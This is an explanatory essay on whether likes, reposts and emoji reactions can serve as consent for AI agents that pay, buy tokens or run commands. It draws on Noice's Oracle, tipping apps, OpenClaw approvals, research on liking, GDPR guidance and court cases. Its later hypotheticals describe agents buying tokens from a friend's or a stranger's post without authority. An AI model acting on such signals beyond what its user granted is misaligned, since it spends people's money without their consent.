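# Likes, Reposts and Reactions as Permission for AI Agents to Act, and How Such Approval Can Be Spoofed

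## Approval signals and the agents that act on them

An approval signal is an action on a platform, such as a like, a repost, an emoji reaction or a short reply, that software treats as a user's permission to act. Most likes only raise the count on a post, but in 2025 a few small companies began using them to trigger other actions. In some of their products, a like sends a few cents to the post's author, and in others it buys a cryptocurrency token. Elsewhere, a tick under a chat message lets a program run a command on its owner's computer.

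The program that receives the signal may be an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks as well as writing text, and is usually built around a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). It can call other programs, move money, change files or publish posts, and it chooses at least some of those steps itself. It therefore needs a way to find out whether its user agrees to what it is about to do. A like is quick and familiar, but people give likes for many social reasons, software can credit a like to the wrong person, and an outsider can sometimes fake one.

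### How a tap becomes an action

The route from thumb to payment has five steps, and it is much the same on every platform.

1. The user taps the heart, picks an emoji or types a reply.

2. The platform records an event. On Farcaster, a social network whose accounts come with cryptocurrency wallets, anyone can inspect these records. The table that the data company Dune publishes gives the account number of the person who reacted, a code for the type of reaction (1 for a like, 2 for a repost), the post, its author and the time. The workplace chat service Slack records nearly the same things, according to Slack's *A member has added an emoji reaction to an item*: the member, the emoji, the message, its author and the time.

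3. Other software learns of the event. Either the platform sends a notice to a web address that a developer has registered (a webhook), or the software asks the platform from time to time. X, formerly Twitter, has offered both. X sends out an event when a user likes a post or when somebody likes one of that user's posts, and X's *Likes lookup* covers the asking route, which returns the accounts that liked a given post or the posts that a given account liked. WhatsApp notifies businesses of reactions to their recent messages and, as Meta's *Reaction messages webhook reference* specifies, notifies them again if the user takes the reaction away.

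4. A rule matches the event. It might run: if this account likes a post by that author, and the wallet has money in it, buy the token that the post names.

5. The agent acts. It sends the payment, places the order or runs the command.

None of these records has a field for an amount of money. The settings of the app that receives the event determine what a like will buy and how much it will cost. The heart on the screen looks the same whether or not any app has a rule for acting on it.

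Matching a like to a payment doesn't require artificial intelligence either. An ordinary if-then rule can do it, and the tipping apps described below need little more. But an AI agent may also have written the post that invites the like, and once it reads the like as approval, it may be able to do much more than send eight cents.

### Solicited and incidental signals

A solicited signal is an approval signal that a person gives in answer to a request stating what the signal will do, such as a tick under the message "Run this command?" An incidental signal is an ordinary like, repost or reaction, made for social reasons, that an agent also treats as approval, such as a heart on a friend's holiday photo that also sends the friend five cents. The platform fills in the same fields for both, but they differ in the message they are attached to and in what the person had read before giving them.

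Three more terms need keeping apart:

- Consent is a person's informed and voluntary agreement to a particular act or class of acts.
- Authentication is establishing who sent a message or signal.
- Authorisation is the decision that a particular action may go ahead.

When a platform can prove that a like is genuine, an agent's rule can still treat it as authorisation for a purchase even though the person only meant to congratulate somebody.

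### Oracle by Noice: liking a post to buy a token

In November 2025 Jesse Pollak, who leads the blockchain network Base, told readers on X that if they liked his post, they would buy Oracle. He was trying out an agent of the same name from Noice, a company previously known for a tipping app. David Christopher explained the mechanism that week in *If You Read This Article, You Buy $oracle*, for the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless.

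Users set up the service on Noice's website by connecting an X account, putting money into a wallet on Base or on Solana (a rival network), and choosing a default amount for each purchase. Everything else happens on X. The agent publishes a post that names a token by its ticker symbol, the user likes the post, and the software buys the default amount of that token. For a second kind of purchase, which Noice calls "super aligned", the user comments "aligned" under the post instead of liking it. The two kinds let users vary the size of their bids. Noice takes a 1% fee on both, and spends fees and realised profits on buying back and destroying the agent's own token, ORACLE.

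The agent buys only tokens on a whitelist, which are issued by founders to raise money from the public online. A token joins the list when the agent posts about it, so the list adds no check that is independent of the agent's recommendation. The list may still be a partial safeguard, since people can submit tokens to Noice by direct message for consideration. The same product picks the token, recommends it and carries out the purchase, with a fee each time.

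Whether a like on one of these posts is solicited depends on how the post is worded. Pollak's post was a very clear request because it stated what a like would do, but the statement was true only for some readers. According to CoinDesk's *oracle*, a price and information page, likes buy tokens only for users who have set up the flow and connected a wallet. Christopher also hinted that the feature did not work for everybody. If a post names a ticker without explaining the effect of a like, the reader has to remember what she agreed to on a website some weeks earlier. The same agent can therefore collect solicited signals from some posts and something closer to incidental ones from others.

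Noice planned to extend the idea to founders it selected, who would launch tokens through Oracle and embed purchases in their own timelines. Christopher thought well-known cryptocurrency commentators might follow, though he wasn't sure. A user could learn to treat one account's posts as a shop, but that gets harder when purchases appear in posts by people she follows for other reasons.

It is unclear whether Oracle still executes purchases. CoinDesk dates the ORACLE token to 11 November 2025 and has since valued the whole circulating supply at about $5,000, but it still describes the agent in the present tense. According to Noice's mid-2026 profile on the token-tracking site DEX Screener, the team was "also working on oracle". The token's low value suggests that few people still care about the product, but it does not show that the agent has stopped.

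### Tipping by like on Farcaster

Oracle grew out of Noice's simpler tipping app, which launched on Farcaster in May 2025 and pays the people whose posts a user interacts with. The user chooses which actions trigger a tip (likes, reposts, comments, quotes, follows), the token and the amount, then gives the app "a couple of permissions", as the team puts it in *NOICE* (2025), its entry on Devfolio, a site for software competitions. After that, the app sends tips in the background, which the team calls "set-and-forget". Bankless' *3 Farcaster Tipping Mini Apps Worth Exploring*, by William M. Peaster, says users can also choose a phrase that triggers a tip when they type it. A contributor to the Arbitrum network's forum wrote in a post titled *Mini Apps* that they had set the app to send one ARB, the network's token, for every like.

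This kind of permission is a standing grant, which someone gives in advance for a class of actions that later signals trigger. The user agrees once, on the settings page. The likes that follow are mostly incidental, because nobody asks for them and the liked posts can be about anything.

*Noice*, an article by the infrastructure supplier Neynar, describes how a like leads to a payment. When someone likes, reposts or comments on a Farcaster post, Neynar's webhooks immediately send the event to Noice. The event joins a queue that can handle thousands of others at the same time, and Noice's software then processes the tip. No person reviews these payments, which are too small to cover the cost of review.

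The tips were small on average. In the app's first ten days, Dune counted more than 281,000 tips from 2,886 wallets, worth about $22,900, or around 8 cents per tip. Each wallet sent roughly 97 tips, worth $8, on average. Dune's count is the only one here that does not come from a company with a stake in the product. Neynar's own undated figures are 1.68 million tips, about 5,000 tippers and $81,000, or some $16 per tipper, but the heaviest users had each given away more than $3,000. Noice has since claimed that $2 million has been paid to 60,000 creators. A single stray like costs little at these averages, but a long run of them can add up to much more.

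Tipn, a rival app, works similarly. The user deposits USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and sets an overall limit and an amount per like. Each like then sends that amount to the author, minus a 10% fee. In Peaster's example, a limit of 100 USDC at 2 cents a like covers 5,000 likes before the user has to top up. According to Neynar's *Tipn*, people had tipped over $400,000 through the app, and on some days made more than 150,000 tips. Neynar supplies Tipn too, so these figures also come from an interested party.

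Two features of Tipn affect what an agent can infer from a like. Tippers earn the app's own token for tipping, so a person may like a post for the reward, whatever she thinks of it. The same like can also send money to different places, because Tipn lets outside developers redirect tips. One developer ran a weekly opt-in event in which participants' tips for the day went into a common pool instead of to the authors. Half the pool went to a random tipper and an author whom that person had tipped, and the organisers used the other half to buy back Tipn's token. Neynar's *Cobuild* describes another variant, in which reactions on Farcaster lead to token purchases.

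The tipping business, like Oracle, has been unstable. Noice had also worked inside Coinbase's wallet app, since renamed Base App, but that app dropped its Farcaster feed in February 2026, as The Block reported in *Base App removes Farcaster-powered Talk feed to sharpen focus on onchain trading* (2026). Noice now describes the tipping app as something it "previously built".

### OpenClaw: a reaction on a message made for it

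OpenClaw uses reactions differently. It is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can run commands on the machine, and a bad command can delete files or leak passwords, so an owner can require it to ask before running one.

On Matrix, an open chat network, OpenClaw sends each approval request as a separate message with ready-made reactions underneath. OpenClaw's *Matrix rich messages and approvals* lists three: a tick to allow the command once, a cross to deny it and, where the owner's policy permits, an infinity sign to allow it always. The approver can also answer by typing a reply that quotes the request's identifier. By default, the request goes to the approver's direct messages. Only people on a list of approvers can decide, so a tick from anyone else in the room has no effect.

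According to OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals*, "allow once" runs the command now, while "always allow" also adds an entry to a list of things the agent may do in future. By default, the entry covers the program regardless of the instructions the agent passes to it. Tapping the infinity sign therefore gives the agent lasting and fairly broad permission, with no more effort than tapping the tick.

According to the advanced notes to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a pending request expires after 30 minutes by default if nobody answers. Nothing runs, and the software reports a denial.

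The tick is therefore a fully solicited signal, because the message is posted only to request approval and hardly anyone has a social reason to put a tick under it. A like on a friend's post, by contrast, has to serve as both applause and payment. According to its spring 2026 documentation, however, OpenClaw ran commands on the host machine without any prompt unless the owner chose stricter settings, so this design protects only the owners who have turned it on.

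### What the gesture saves, and a $5 example

These systems are attractive because a like needs no extra screen and no new habit. Confirming an 8-cent tip on a separate page would take more attention than so small a payment justifies, and few people would ever send one. In a promotional article, Neynar promises payment with "no external websites, no friction", and there is some evidence that friction matters. Solana Blinks, an earlier attempt to put blockchain transactions inside X, required users to install a particular wallet and switch on certain features, and it did not become popular. Christopher thought that Oracle's simplicity might give it a better chance. People who tried Noice's tipping seem to have liked it, since Dune reported a 90% return rate, though over only ten days. OpenClaw reduces waiting, because an owner who is on a train can answer from her phone and the agent can continue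 before she gets home.

A hypothetical user has connected her account to an agent that buys the token named in any post she likes. She has set it to spend $5 per like, with a cap of $50 a day, so after ten likes it buys nothing more until the next day. Each purchase is about sixty times the average tip in Noice's first days. The cap limits her losses, but it still allows $1,500 in purchases over a 30-day month.

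A user sees a post that reads "like this to buy $5 of the token", thinks it over and likes it. Later, a friend posts that he has left his job to start a company, and mentions the company's token in the last line. She likes that post too, because she is pleased for him. Her agent receives two events with the same fields, applies the same rule to each and spends $10 in total. She may not notice the second purchase until she next checks her wallet.

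## What people mean by a like or a repost

The user in the last example liked her friend's post to congratulate him, and her agent bought $5 of a token. How often an agent would make that mistake depends on what people usually mean by a like. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people, and the answers vary widely.

### Why people like posts

*More than Liking and Bookmarking?* (Meier, Elsweiler and Wilson, 2014) surveyed 606 Twitter users about the favourite button, a star since replaced with a heart. Only 395 knew what the button did, and 290 used it. Their reasons varied widely, and the same person didn't always press it for the same reason. Some wanted to find a tweet again later, while others wanted a more private exchange than a public reply allows. According to the European Journalism Observatory's summary of the survey, some people favourited nearly every tweet in their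 feed, much as they would mark email as read. An agent that treated those users' favourites as permission to buy would have bought nearly every product in their feeds.

Many likes are a way of saying thank you. *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2022) looked at tweets that wished somebody a happy birthday. When the greeting named a public account, that account had liked it 56.1% of the time. A birthday greeting contains nothing to agree or disagree with, so these likes were presumably meant as thanks.

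Other likes are polite gestures. Close friends on Instagram like each other's posts whether or not the friend liked their last one, while acquaintances tend to return likes they have received, according to the University of Bath's *Relationships matter more than emotion when it comes to likes on Instagram*. Kseniya Stsiampkouskaya, who worked on the study, compares the habit to grooming. *Facebook users' motivation for clicking the "Like" button*, a survey of 743 university students, also lists compliance, conformity and a wish to belong among the motives for liking, alongside enjoyment and usefulness. In *The social significance of the Facebook Like button*, a classroom survey from 2013, 26 Finnish students described their likes, and the researchers interpreted the likes as a way to manage impressions and keep up ties.

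Some likes are ironic. Hayes, Carr and Wohn, in *One Click, Many Meanings*, ran focus groups with 25 people and interviewed 26, and found both sincere and ironic uses of one-click responses. They concluded that a like may reveal as much about the relationship between two people as about the post. Their samples are too small to show how common ironic likes are, but they are probably a minority. *Assessing the cognitive and communicative properties of Facebook Reactions and Likes* surveyed 255 people aged 18 to 24, who judged likes, and every reaction except the angry face, to be more literal than not. Hostile likes are harder to gauge. Meier told a reporter that his team hadn't considered "hate-favoriting" (The Week, *Why we favorite on Twitter, according to science*).

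Much of this research is about ten years old, relies on what people remember or are willing to admit, and draws heavily on students. Arif and Ragsdale, in an article that uses figures from 2024, still call the motives behind Instagram likes "largely unknown". The studies establish that people have many motives, but we can't tell from them what percentage of likes express approval.

### Reposts and agreement

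A repost is a stronger signal than a like, because it puts the post in front of the user's own followers. The best evidence that it means approval comes from *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (Metaxas, Mustafaraj and colleagues, 2014), which combined a survey of users, a study of user profiles and a review of more than 100 research papers. It concluded that a retweet indicates interest in a message, trust in the message and its author, and agreement with its content.

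That result applies only to verbatim reposts, since Metaxas and his co-authors excluded retweets that the user had modified. Someone who opposes a post can draw attention to it by reposting it with a comment, and a tipping app such as Noice, which can also treat quotes as triggers, would then pay the author she opposes. Even a repost without a comment can be ambiguous. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, had records of a very large number of shares but could not distinguish people who agreed with an article from people who shared it to debunk it.

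A researcher who counts a million retweets can tolerate this ambiguity, because the exceptions may not change the overall result. But an agent acts on one person's repost, and if the agent misreads it, that person bears the consequences.

### Sharing and voting without reading

People also share many links they have not opened. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, S. Shyam Sundar and his co-authors analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75% of forwarded links were "shares without clicks", passed on by people who had not clicked them first. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the data covered links shared more than 100 times by users in the United States. Sundar, who called the result "very scary", had expected people to have read and thought about an article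 before sharing it, and perhaps to be championing it.

Bailey and her co-authors used an earlier version of the same Facebook data and put the figure at about 42%, which seems to contradict the later study. The gap probably comes from how they counted. They treated "shares" and "shares without clicks" as separate groups and added them together, but according to Meta's *Private environment data tables*, "shares" appears to cover everybody who shared the link. If 100 people share a link and 75 of them never clicked it, then 75% shared without clicking. Adding the 75 to the 100 counts those people twice and gives 75 out of 175, or about 43%. The two results are therefore quite consistent, although Facebook had also mistakenly left half of its American users out of the earlier data.

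Reddit users also often vote on posts they haven't opened. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, used a browser extension to record the activity of 309 volunteers for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73%) they had opened neither the content nor the comments. Nearly a third of those who voted had opened one or the other before less than 20% of their votes, and only about 17% had done so before at least 80%. The volunteers may not be typical, but the extension logged what they did, which is better evidence than a survey answer.

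The evidence from Twitter is less direct. A 2016 study of 2.8 million shares, reported by Fortune (2016), became known for finding that nobody had clicked 59% of the shared links. That figure can't be read as a percentage of people, because about 9% of the links attracted some 90% of the clicks. In *Do we Read what we Share?*, Holmström, Jonsson and colleagues (2019) tracked 1,448 links to news articles for five days each and found 119 with more retweets than clicks. Some of those retweets may have come from bots or from people who had reached the article another way. But a link with plenty of clicks can also have many sharers who never opened it, and the count of 119 misses them.

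Someone who shares a story without clicking on it may still know its main point. MediaShift's *Why It’s OK to Share This Story Without Reading It* (2016) argues that a good headline may contain enough news to be worth sharing. The Facebook results partly fit this view, since people more often shared political links without clicking on them when the content matched their own politics. Many of them may have sincerely endorsed the headline.

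For an agent, the distinction matters most when a post links to its terms. A user who likes "Back my friend's new token" has probably read those five words. If the fee, the issuer and the risks are on a linked page, the agent has no good reason to assume she has seen them. The Facebook data can't show how often people like a post without opening its link, because Meta's tables have a column for shares without clicks but not for likes without clicks.

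### Accidental and habitual likes

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of accidental likes, though some respondents to the survey by Meier and colleagues said they had pressed the button by mistake. Even a low rate could matter to a heavy user. If, for illustration, one like in 200 were a slip, somebody who liked 40 posts a day would make about six slips a month. At Noice's early average of 8 cents per tip, they would cost her 48 cents. If each slip set off a $5 purchase instead, the six would cost $30. She could take a like back when she noticed it, but that alone would not return the money.

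Habit may be the larger problem. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Dornsife college found that frequent users start out choosing consciously to like and share, but gradually do both automatically. A user who likes a post out of habit means to press the heart but may give it almost no thought. Sundar partly blames ease of use, arguing in Advanced Science News' *Study finds 75% of Facebook links shared without clicking or reading* that people think less about what they are doing when buttons are easy to click. He recommends adding friction before a share, whereas like-triggered payments remove it.

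### From a like to an action in four steps

An agent that acts on incidental likes is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The user liked the post.
2. People who like a post endorse it.
3. Whoever endorses a post about an action wants that action done.
4. So the user wants it done.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so any mistake must be in the premises. Even if nobody else has used the account, the premise that the user liked the post doesn't establish that they decided to, because people can like posts by accident or out of habit. The premise that people endorse what they like is often true, and the work by Metaxas and colleagues suggests that it is true more often of reposts. But it is false of likes used as bookmarks or meant ironically, and it may not be true of likes given as thanks or as a favour to a friend. When people do endorse something by liking a post,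 it may be a headline or the person who wrote the post.

Even if the like was deliberate and the user sincerely endorses every word of the post, she may not want the action done. A man who likes his sister's post about selling her flat and moving to Portugal may think it's a good idea without wanting to sell his own flat. Similarly, a user who likes a post about buying a token may think the purchase was clever, or be glad that her friend has found a backer, without wanting to own any of the tokens.

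A like may, however, carry some information about what a person would buy. *The Role of Guanxi and Positive Emotions*, a study of likes on the Chinese app WeChat, cites earlier marketing research in which using the like button could increase customers' intentions to buy. That would justify showing a person an advertisement, but intending to buy something at some point does not mean she has decided to buy $5 of it now.

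A made-up example shows how much this step matters. Suppose 99% of a user's likes on token posts are deliberate, 90% of the deliberate likes are endorsements, and she wants to buy the token in one of every twenty posts she endorses. If an agent bought the token each time she liked a post, she would want only about 4.5% of the purchases, leaving aside any token she wants without endorsing the post. If the agent knew exactly which posts she endorsed and bought only those tokens, the figure would rise only to 5%.

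Even if the user wants something done, the agent still needs to know who should do it, when, and how much of her money to spend. A woman who wants her kitchen painted has not told a particular painter to start this morning at his usual price.

### Fixing the meaning by agreement

Supporters of these systems have a good reply, which is that people can agree on what a signal means. Raising a hand has no natural connection to offering $400 for a chair, but at an auction it counts as a bid, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know why people raise their hands. If a user has agreed that a like means "buy", the agent can apply that rule without settling whether a like is an endorsement.

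A gesture can count as a bid at an auction because two conditions hold. First, both sides know the rule, since the bidder came to an auction and the auctioneer has just announced the lot and the price. Second, people generally avoid using the gesture for anything else during the bidding, such as waving to friends. Numbered paddles make the second condition easier to meet because people rarely use them for anything but bidding.

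A like on a public feed can meet the condition about knowing the rule, because a user who has set an amount per like has been told the rule, even if she later forgets it. The like usually fails the other condition, because her setting gives the heart a new meaning for her agent without removing the existing ones. She still uses the heart to thank people, save posts and encourage friends, often within the same minute, and the people who receive those hearts still read them in the old way. *How Affective Is a "like"?* surveyed 323 American adults, who saw likes and similar responses as social support, even though the buttons carry no such meaning in themselves. Carr, Wohn and Hayes (2016), in *As social support*, found that people interpret the same cue differently depending on who sent it and in what situation.

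She also can't easily reserve likes for purchases. Close friends expect likes from one another, so if she withholds one to avoid buying a token, her friend may wonder what he has done wrong.

An agreement about what a signal means is much more likely to work when the signal has no other use. A tick under an OpenClaw approval request has an agreed meaning and no other use. The same is more or less true of the word "aligned" typed under one of Oracle's posts, because few people would write it there for any other reason. A like can also work under a post that states what the like will authorize, provided that the account publishes nothing else a reader might want to applaud. On a chat service with a full set of emoji, a user could reserve one she never otherwise sends. If a platform offers only a heart, typing a word would work better.

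## When a signal counts as consent

A user and a developer can agree that a like means "buy", but the agreement counts only if the user consented to it. To consent, a person must know what the other side proposes, agree to that specific proposal freely and by a clear act, and be able to change her mind.

### The conditions, and what European regulators make of a swipe

European data-protection lawyers have worked out these conditions in detail. When a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which guides the national regulators, explains these terms in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

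A person can't agree to something she doesn't know about. Before agreeing to buy a token, she needs to know at least which token it is, how much she will spend and what the fee is. A link is a poor place for those details because she may never open it.

The agreement must also cover what the company does. According to Ecovis' *European Data Protection Board adopts guidelines on consent under the GDPR*, a note from an advisory firm, it must be obvious that the person has consented to the particular use of her data. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this point in a 2019 case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery and showed entrants a box about cookies that was already ticked. The court held that neither leaving the tick in place nor pressing the button to enter the lottery was consent to the cookies. People pressed the button on purpose, but they did it to enter the lottery.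 The same problem arises when an agent treats a heart on a friend's post as an order for a token.

Consent must also be free. Lefevre's *Cookie Walls And Scrolling Don't Make The Grade* explains that the EDPB rejects consent obtained through a "cookie wall", which keeps visitors out of a website until they accept tracking. A service that hid posts until users liked them would probably meet the same objection. Milder pressure is harder to judge. Tipn rewards tippers with tokens, and friends expect likes from one another, but a person can turn down a reward or disappoint a friend without losing access to a service.

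Under the EDPB's guidelines, scrolling or swiping through a web page never counts as consent. Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR* gives the Board's reasons, which are that it may be hard to tell these movements from ones people make for other purposes, and hard to let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The Board does allow other gestures, such as swiping a bar on a screen, waving at a smart camera or turning a phone in a figure of eight, provided that the user has clear information and the motion clearly means agreement to a specific request.

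The same swipe can therefore be consent in one place and not in another. Swiping a bar beside a written request has one obvious meaning, while a reader who swipes on a news page usually wants the next paragraph. A solicited signal is like the swipe on the bar. An incidental like has the first of the two defects that the Board finds in scrolling, because software can't easily tell it from likes given for other reasons. It doesn't have the second, because a like is easy to take back.

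Under the Guidelines, a consent request may also have to interrupt the user to work, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020). That is awkward for products whose main appeal is that they don't interrupt the user. Such a product could still interrupt once, at enrolment, and its defenders can argue that one proper interruption is enough.

Data-protection consent is one of several legal standards. It concerns what a company may do with a person's information and doesn't settle whether she has bought something. A company can use some personal data without consent, such as an address it needs to deliver goods. Outside data protection, a surgeon has to explain the risks before a patient's agreement counts, while a greengrocer can take a nod as an order. Purchases mostly fall under contract law, which Canadian courts have recently had to apply to an emoji.

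### A thumbs-up for 87 tonnes of flax

Chris Achter's farming company in Saskatchewan had sold grain to South West Terminal for years. On 26 March 2021 Kent Mickleborough, a buyer for the terminal, texted his clients a price for flax. He then spoke to Achter by phone and drew up a contract for 87 tonnes at C$17 a bushel. He signed it and sent Achter a photo of the front page with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with only a thumbs-up emoji.

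Achter's flax crop failed, and he delivered none. By the end of November flax was trading at $41 a bushel, and the terminal sued for the difference. Achter said the emoji meant only that he had received the message. He had expected the full contract to follow by fax or email, and said he would never have agreed without a clause to protect him if the crop failed.

In *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), Justice Keene of the Court of King's Bench for Saskatchewan found for South West Terminal and awarded it $82,200.21. He judged Achter's conduct by how it would look to a reasonable bystander who knew the background, rather than by what Achter privately meant by the emoji.

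Achter's earlier dealings counted against him. In 2020 he had answered three similar requests with "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and had delivered the grain each time. The first time, he added that he couldn't work out how to sign on his new phone, and the deal went ahead anyway. The objection that Mickleborough had photographed only the front of the contract, when the general terms were on the back, also failed because Achter had seen those terms many times before.

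In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan upheld the decision by two to one. Keene had asked only what this thumbs-up meant as an answer to that request, given how the two men usually did business. Chief Justice Leurer wrote that Keene would have been wrong to suggest that a thumbs-up always means "I agree". The dissenting judge, Barrington-Foote, also thought there was a contract, but he disagreed with the majority about a provincial statute under which courts generally enforce a sale of goods worth $50 or more only if there is a signed note of it. In his view, a "yes" from a known phone number was not a signature. In 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

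This reasoning gives much stronger support for treating solicited signals as consent than incidental ones. An owner who adds a tick under an OpenClaw approval request is answering a direct question about a stated command, and has usually answered many such questions before. A like on a public post may not respond to any question or stated terms, and the person may never have used likes to give approval. Leurer left open whether the emoji could have served as a signature if Achter had not sent it in reply to a message, or if the two sides had never dealt with each other this way.

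Mickleborough's first text also resembles a public post, because he sent it to many farmers at once. The Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan treated it as an invitation to negotiate, which a farmer can't turn into a contract just by saying yes. A thumbs-up in reply to that text probably wouldn't have formed a contract, since the text didn't give a quantity.

The wording of Saskatchewan's electronic documents law is another obstacle to treating a like as acceptance. The law lets people accept an offer by clicking on an "appropriately designated icon". A button marked "buy" clearly qualifies, but it is doubtful that a heart does, because the platform designated it for something else. Someone who posts an offer might argue that the caption gave the heart a new purpose.

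### Fraley v. Facebook: a like reused in an advertisement

In January 2011 Facebook introduced Sponsored Stories, advertisements made from its members' likes. If a member liked a company's page, Facebook could show her friends her name, her picture and a statement that she liked the company, next to the company's logo. Facebook turned the feature on by default. Angel Fraley liked the page of Rosetta Stone, which sells language-learning software, to get a free demonstration, and then appeared in an advertisement for the company.

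Fraley and other members sued, arguing that Facebook had used their names and faces commercially without their consent. Facebook replied that members had chosen to like these pages, knowing that their friends would typically see the likes, and that a Sponsored Story only showed the same information again to some of the same people. In *Facebook “Sponsored Stories” Publicity Rights Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the legal blogger Eric Goldman called the like button "semantically ambiguous" and objected that Facebook was turning its data into apparent endorsements.

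In her 2011 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead. Facebook had submitted six documents and screenshots to show that its members had consented. *Prometheus Bound*, a law-journal article by Medzini, reports that the court questioned whether one of the web pages existed when Sponsored Stories began. The named plaintiffs had joined Facebook before then, so whatever they accepted on joining can't have described the feature. Developers of AI agents face a similar difficulty whenever they add a new power after users have signed up.

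No court decided whether those likes amounted to consent. The parties in *Fraley et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2013) settled, and Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the terms. The settlement covered some 150 million members and created a $20 million fund. So few people filed claims that each claimant could receive $15. Facebook agreed to tell members more about how it used their names and pictures and to give them more control over that use, but it did not have to ask their permission first. Seeborg saw a significant risk that the plaintiffs would lose on consent if the case continued.

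He also doubted that they could have shown any real harm. Someone whose like triggered a purchase with her money could show harm more easily, because the purchase would be on record. But Oracle has a stronger case on consent than Facebook had, because its users choose to enrol and must fund a wallet before anything can happen.

### What the user has shown her agent

Agency law covers people, such as brokers and estate agents, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of this law quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), the principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting for her and keeps a right to control what the agent does. To manifest assent is to show it by words or conduct. A human agent has actual authority to take a step if he reasonably believes at the time, based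 on what the principal has shown him, that she wants him to take it.

The principal therefore has to show her wishes to the agent. A user who presses a tick under her agent's question is answering the agent, but when she likes a friend's post she is addressing the friend, even though the agent also receives the signal. A human assistant who saw his employer applaud at a colleague's product launch would not buy the product unless she had already told him to treat her applause as an instruction to buy.

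Desai, who teaches business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think applying agency law directly to AI agents is a mistake, because software needs different controls from people. They instead use the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. They find that current computer science is missing some of these goals, including loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest. Oracle has an obvious conflict of interest, since Noice earns a fee each time the software counts a doubtful like as a yes.

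### The case for a standing grant

The best argument for treating a like as approval is that the user authorized her agent beforehand. In the set-up instructions given by Christopher (2025) in *Noice's New Token Surge*, the last step is to start liking Oracle's posts. On this view, she gives a standing permission on the set-up page, where she has time to think, and each later like only triggers it. There is then no need to ask what she felt when she tapped the heart, just as nobody asks whether a tenant consented again each month when her bank automatically paid the rent.

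A trigger doesn't have to express anything. An investor can tell a broker to buy shares if the price falls below $10, and the order is valid even though the falling price is not a message from her. If a date or a price can trigger a payment, ambiguity seems a poor reason to rule out a like as a trigger.

For tipping, this argument is mostly right. Someone who tells an app to send 5 cents to the author of every post she likes has already chosen the amount and the rule for who receives it. It hardly matters whether she likes a post out of admiration or politeness, because she agreed to tip for every like. She may still like a post by accident, but each mistake costs her only 5 cents.

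Token purchases are harder to defend in this way. The user doesn't decide at set-up which tokens to buy, so each like, unlike the date rent is due, has to express that decision. The whitelist also grows after she enrolls, so her permission can cover tokens that didn't exist when she gave it. Investors sometimes give a broker that much discretion, but they generally expect him to put their interests first.

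A like is also a less reliable trigger for an agent than a fixed date, such as the first of the month for paying rent. The date arrives regardless of anyone's motives, but a person may like a post just to be nice to a friend.

None of this defeats the standing-grant argument, but if the like doesn't have to meet the conditions of consent, the grant made on the set-up page does. The page has to tell the user whose posts count, which actions trigger a purchase, how the agent chooses tokens and how she can stop it. She also has to agree by doing something more definite than leaving a default switched on. A spending cap limits what she can lose through a bad grant, but it can't make up for missing consent.

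### Five likes and reposts

Suppose a user has enrolled with an agent that works like Oracle, at $5 per like. The set-up page told her that liking the agent's own posts would buy the tokens named in them.

A week later the agent posts about a token, and she likes the post. This is the easiest case because she remembers the rule, the post falls within it, and she isn't liking it to please a friend, since the agent wrote it. The agent can reasonably buy. She may have liked the post by accident, but she could also tap a "buy" button by accident.

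Now suppose that eight months have passed, she has forgotten enrolling, and she likes the agent's post because it contains a joke. A court applying the bystander test might well decide that she had placed an order, because somebody who knew about the enrolment and saw no sign that she had changed her mind would take the like as one. Under the conditions of consent, however, she did not give informed consent to this purchase, since she no longer knew what the like would do. The court's decision would settle who bears the loss, but not whether she wanted the token. A developer who cared about both could repeat the rule in every post, for example "a like buys $5 of this", so that users who read it would know what a like does before giving one.

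In the third case, the same user likes a friend's post about a token on the whitelist. Her enrolment doesn't cover this like, because she agreed only to a rule about the agent's own posts. An agent that bought the token would exceed its authority. The developer could have written a broader rule covering any post that names a listed token, but she would have had to agree to it at set-up. But if the friend's post says plainly that a like will buy the token, the agent supports such posts, and she reads that statement before liking the post, her like is close to a solicited signal.

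In the fourth case, a person who has never enrolled likes Jesse Pollak's "if you like this" post about Oracle because everyone else seems to be joining in. Usually nothing happens, since she has no wallet for the software to draw on. But suppose she has a general-purpose AI agent with access to her payment card, and it reads the post, sees her like and concludes that she wants the token. The agent has no authority to buy, because it is relying on Pollak's words, and a stranger can't give it permission by announcing what her like means. Her like probably doesn't form a contract either. The judge at the King's Bench for Saskatchewan identified the parties, the property and the price as the essential terms of the flax deal. Pollak names the token but no seller, price or quantity.

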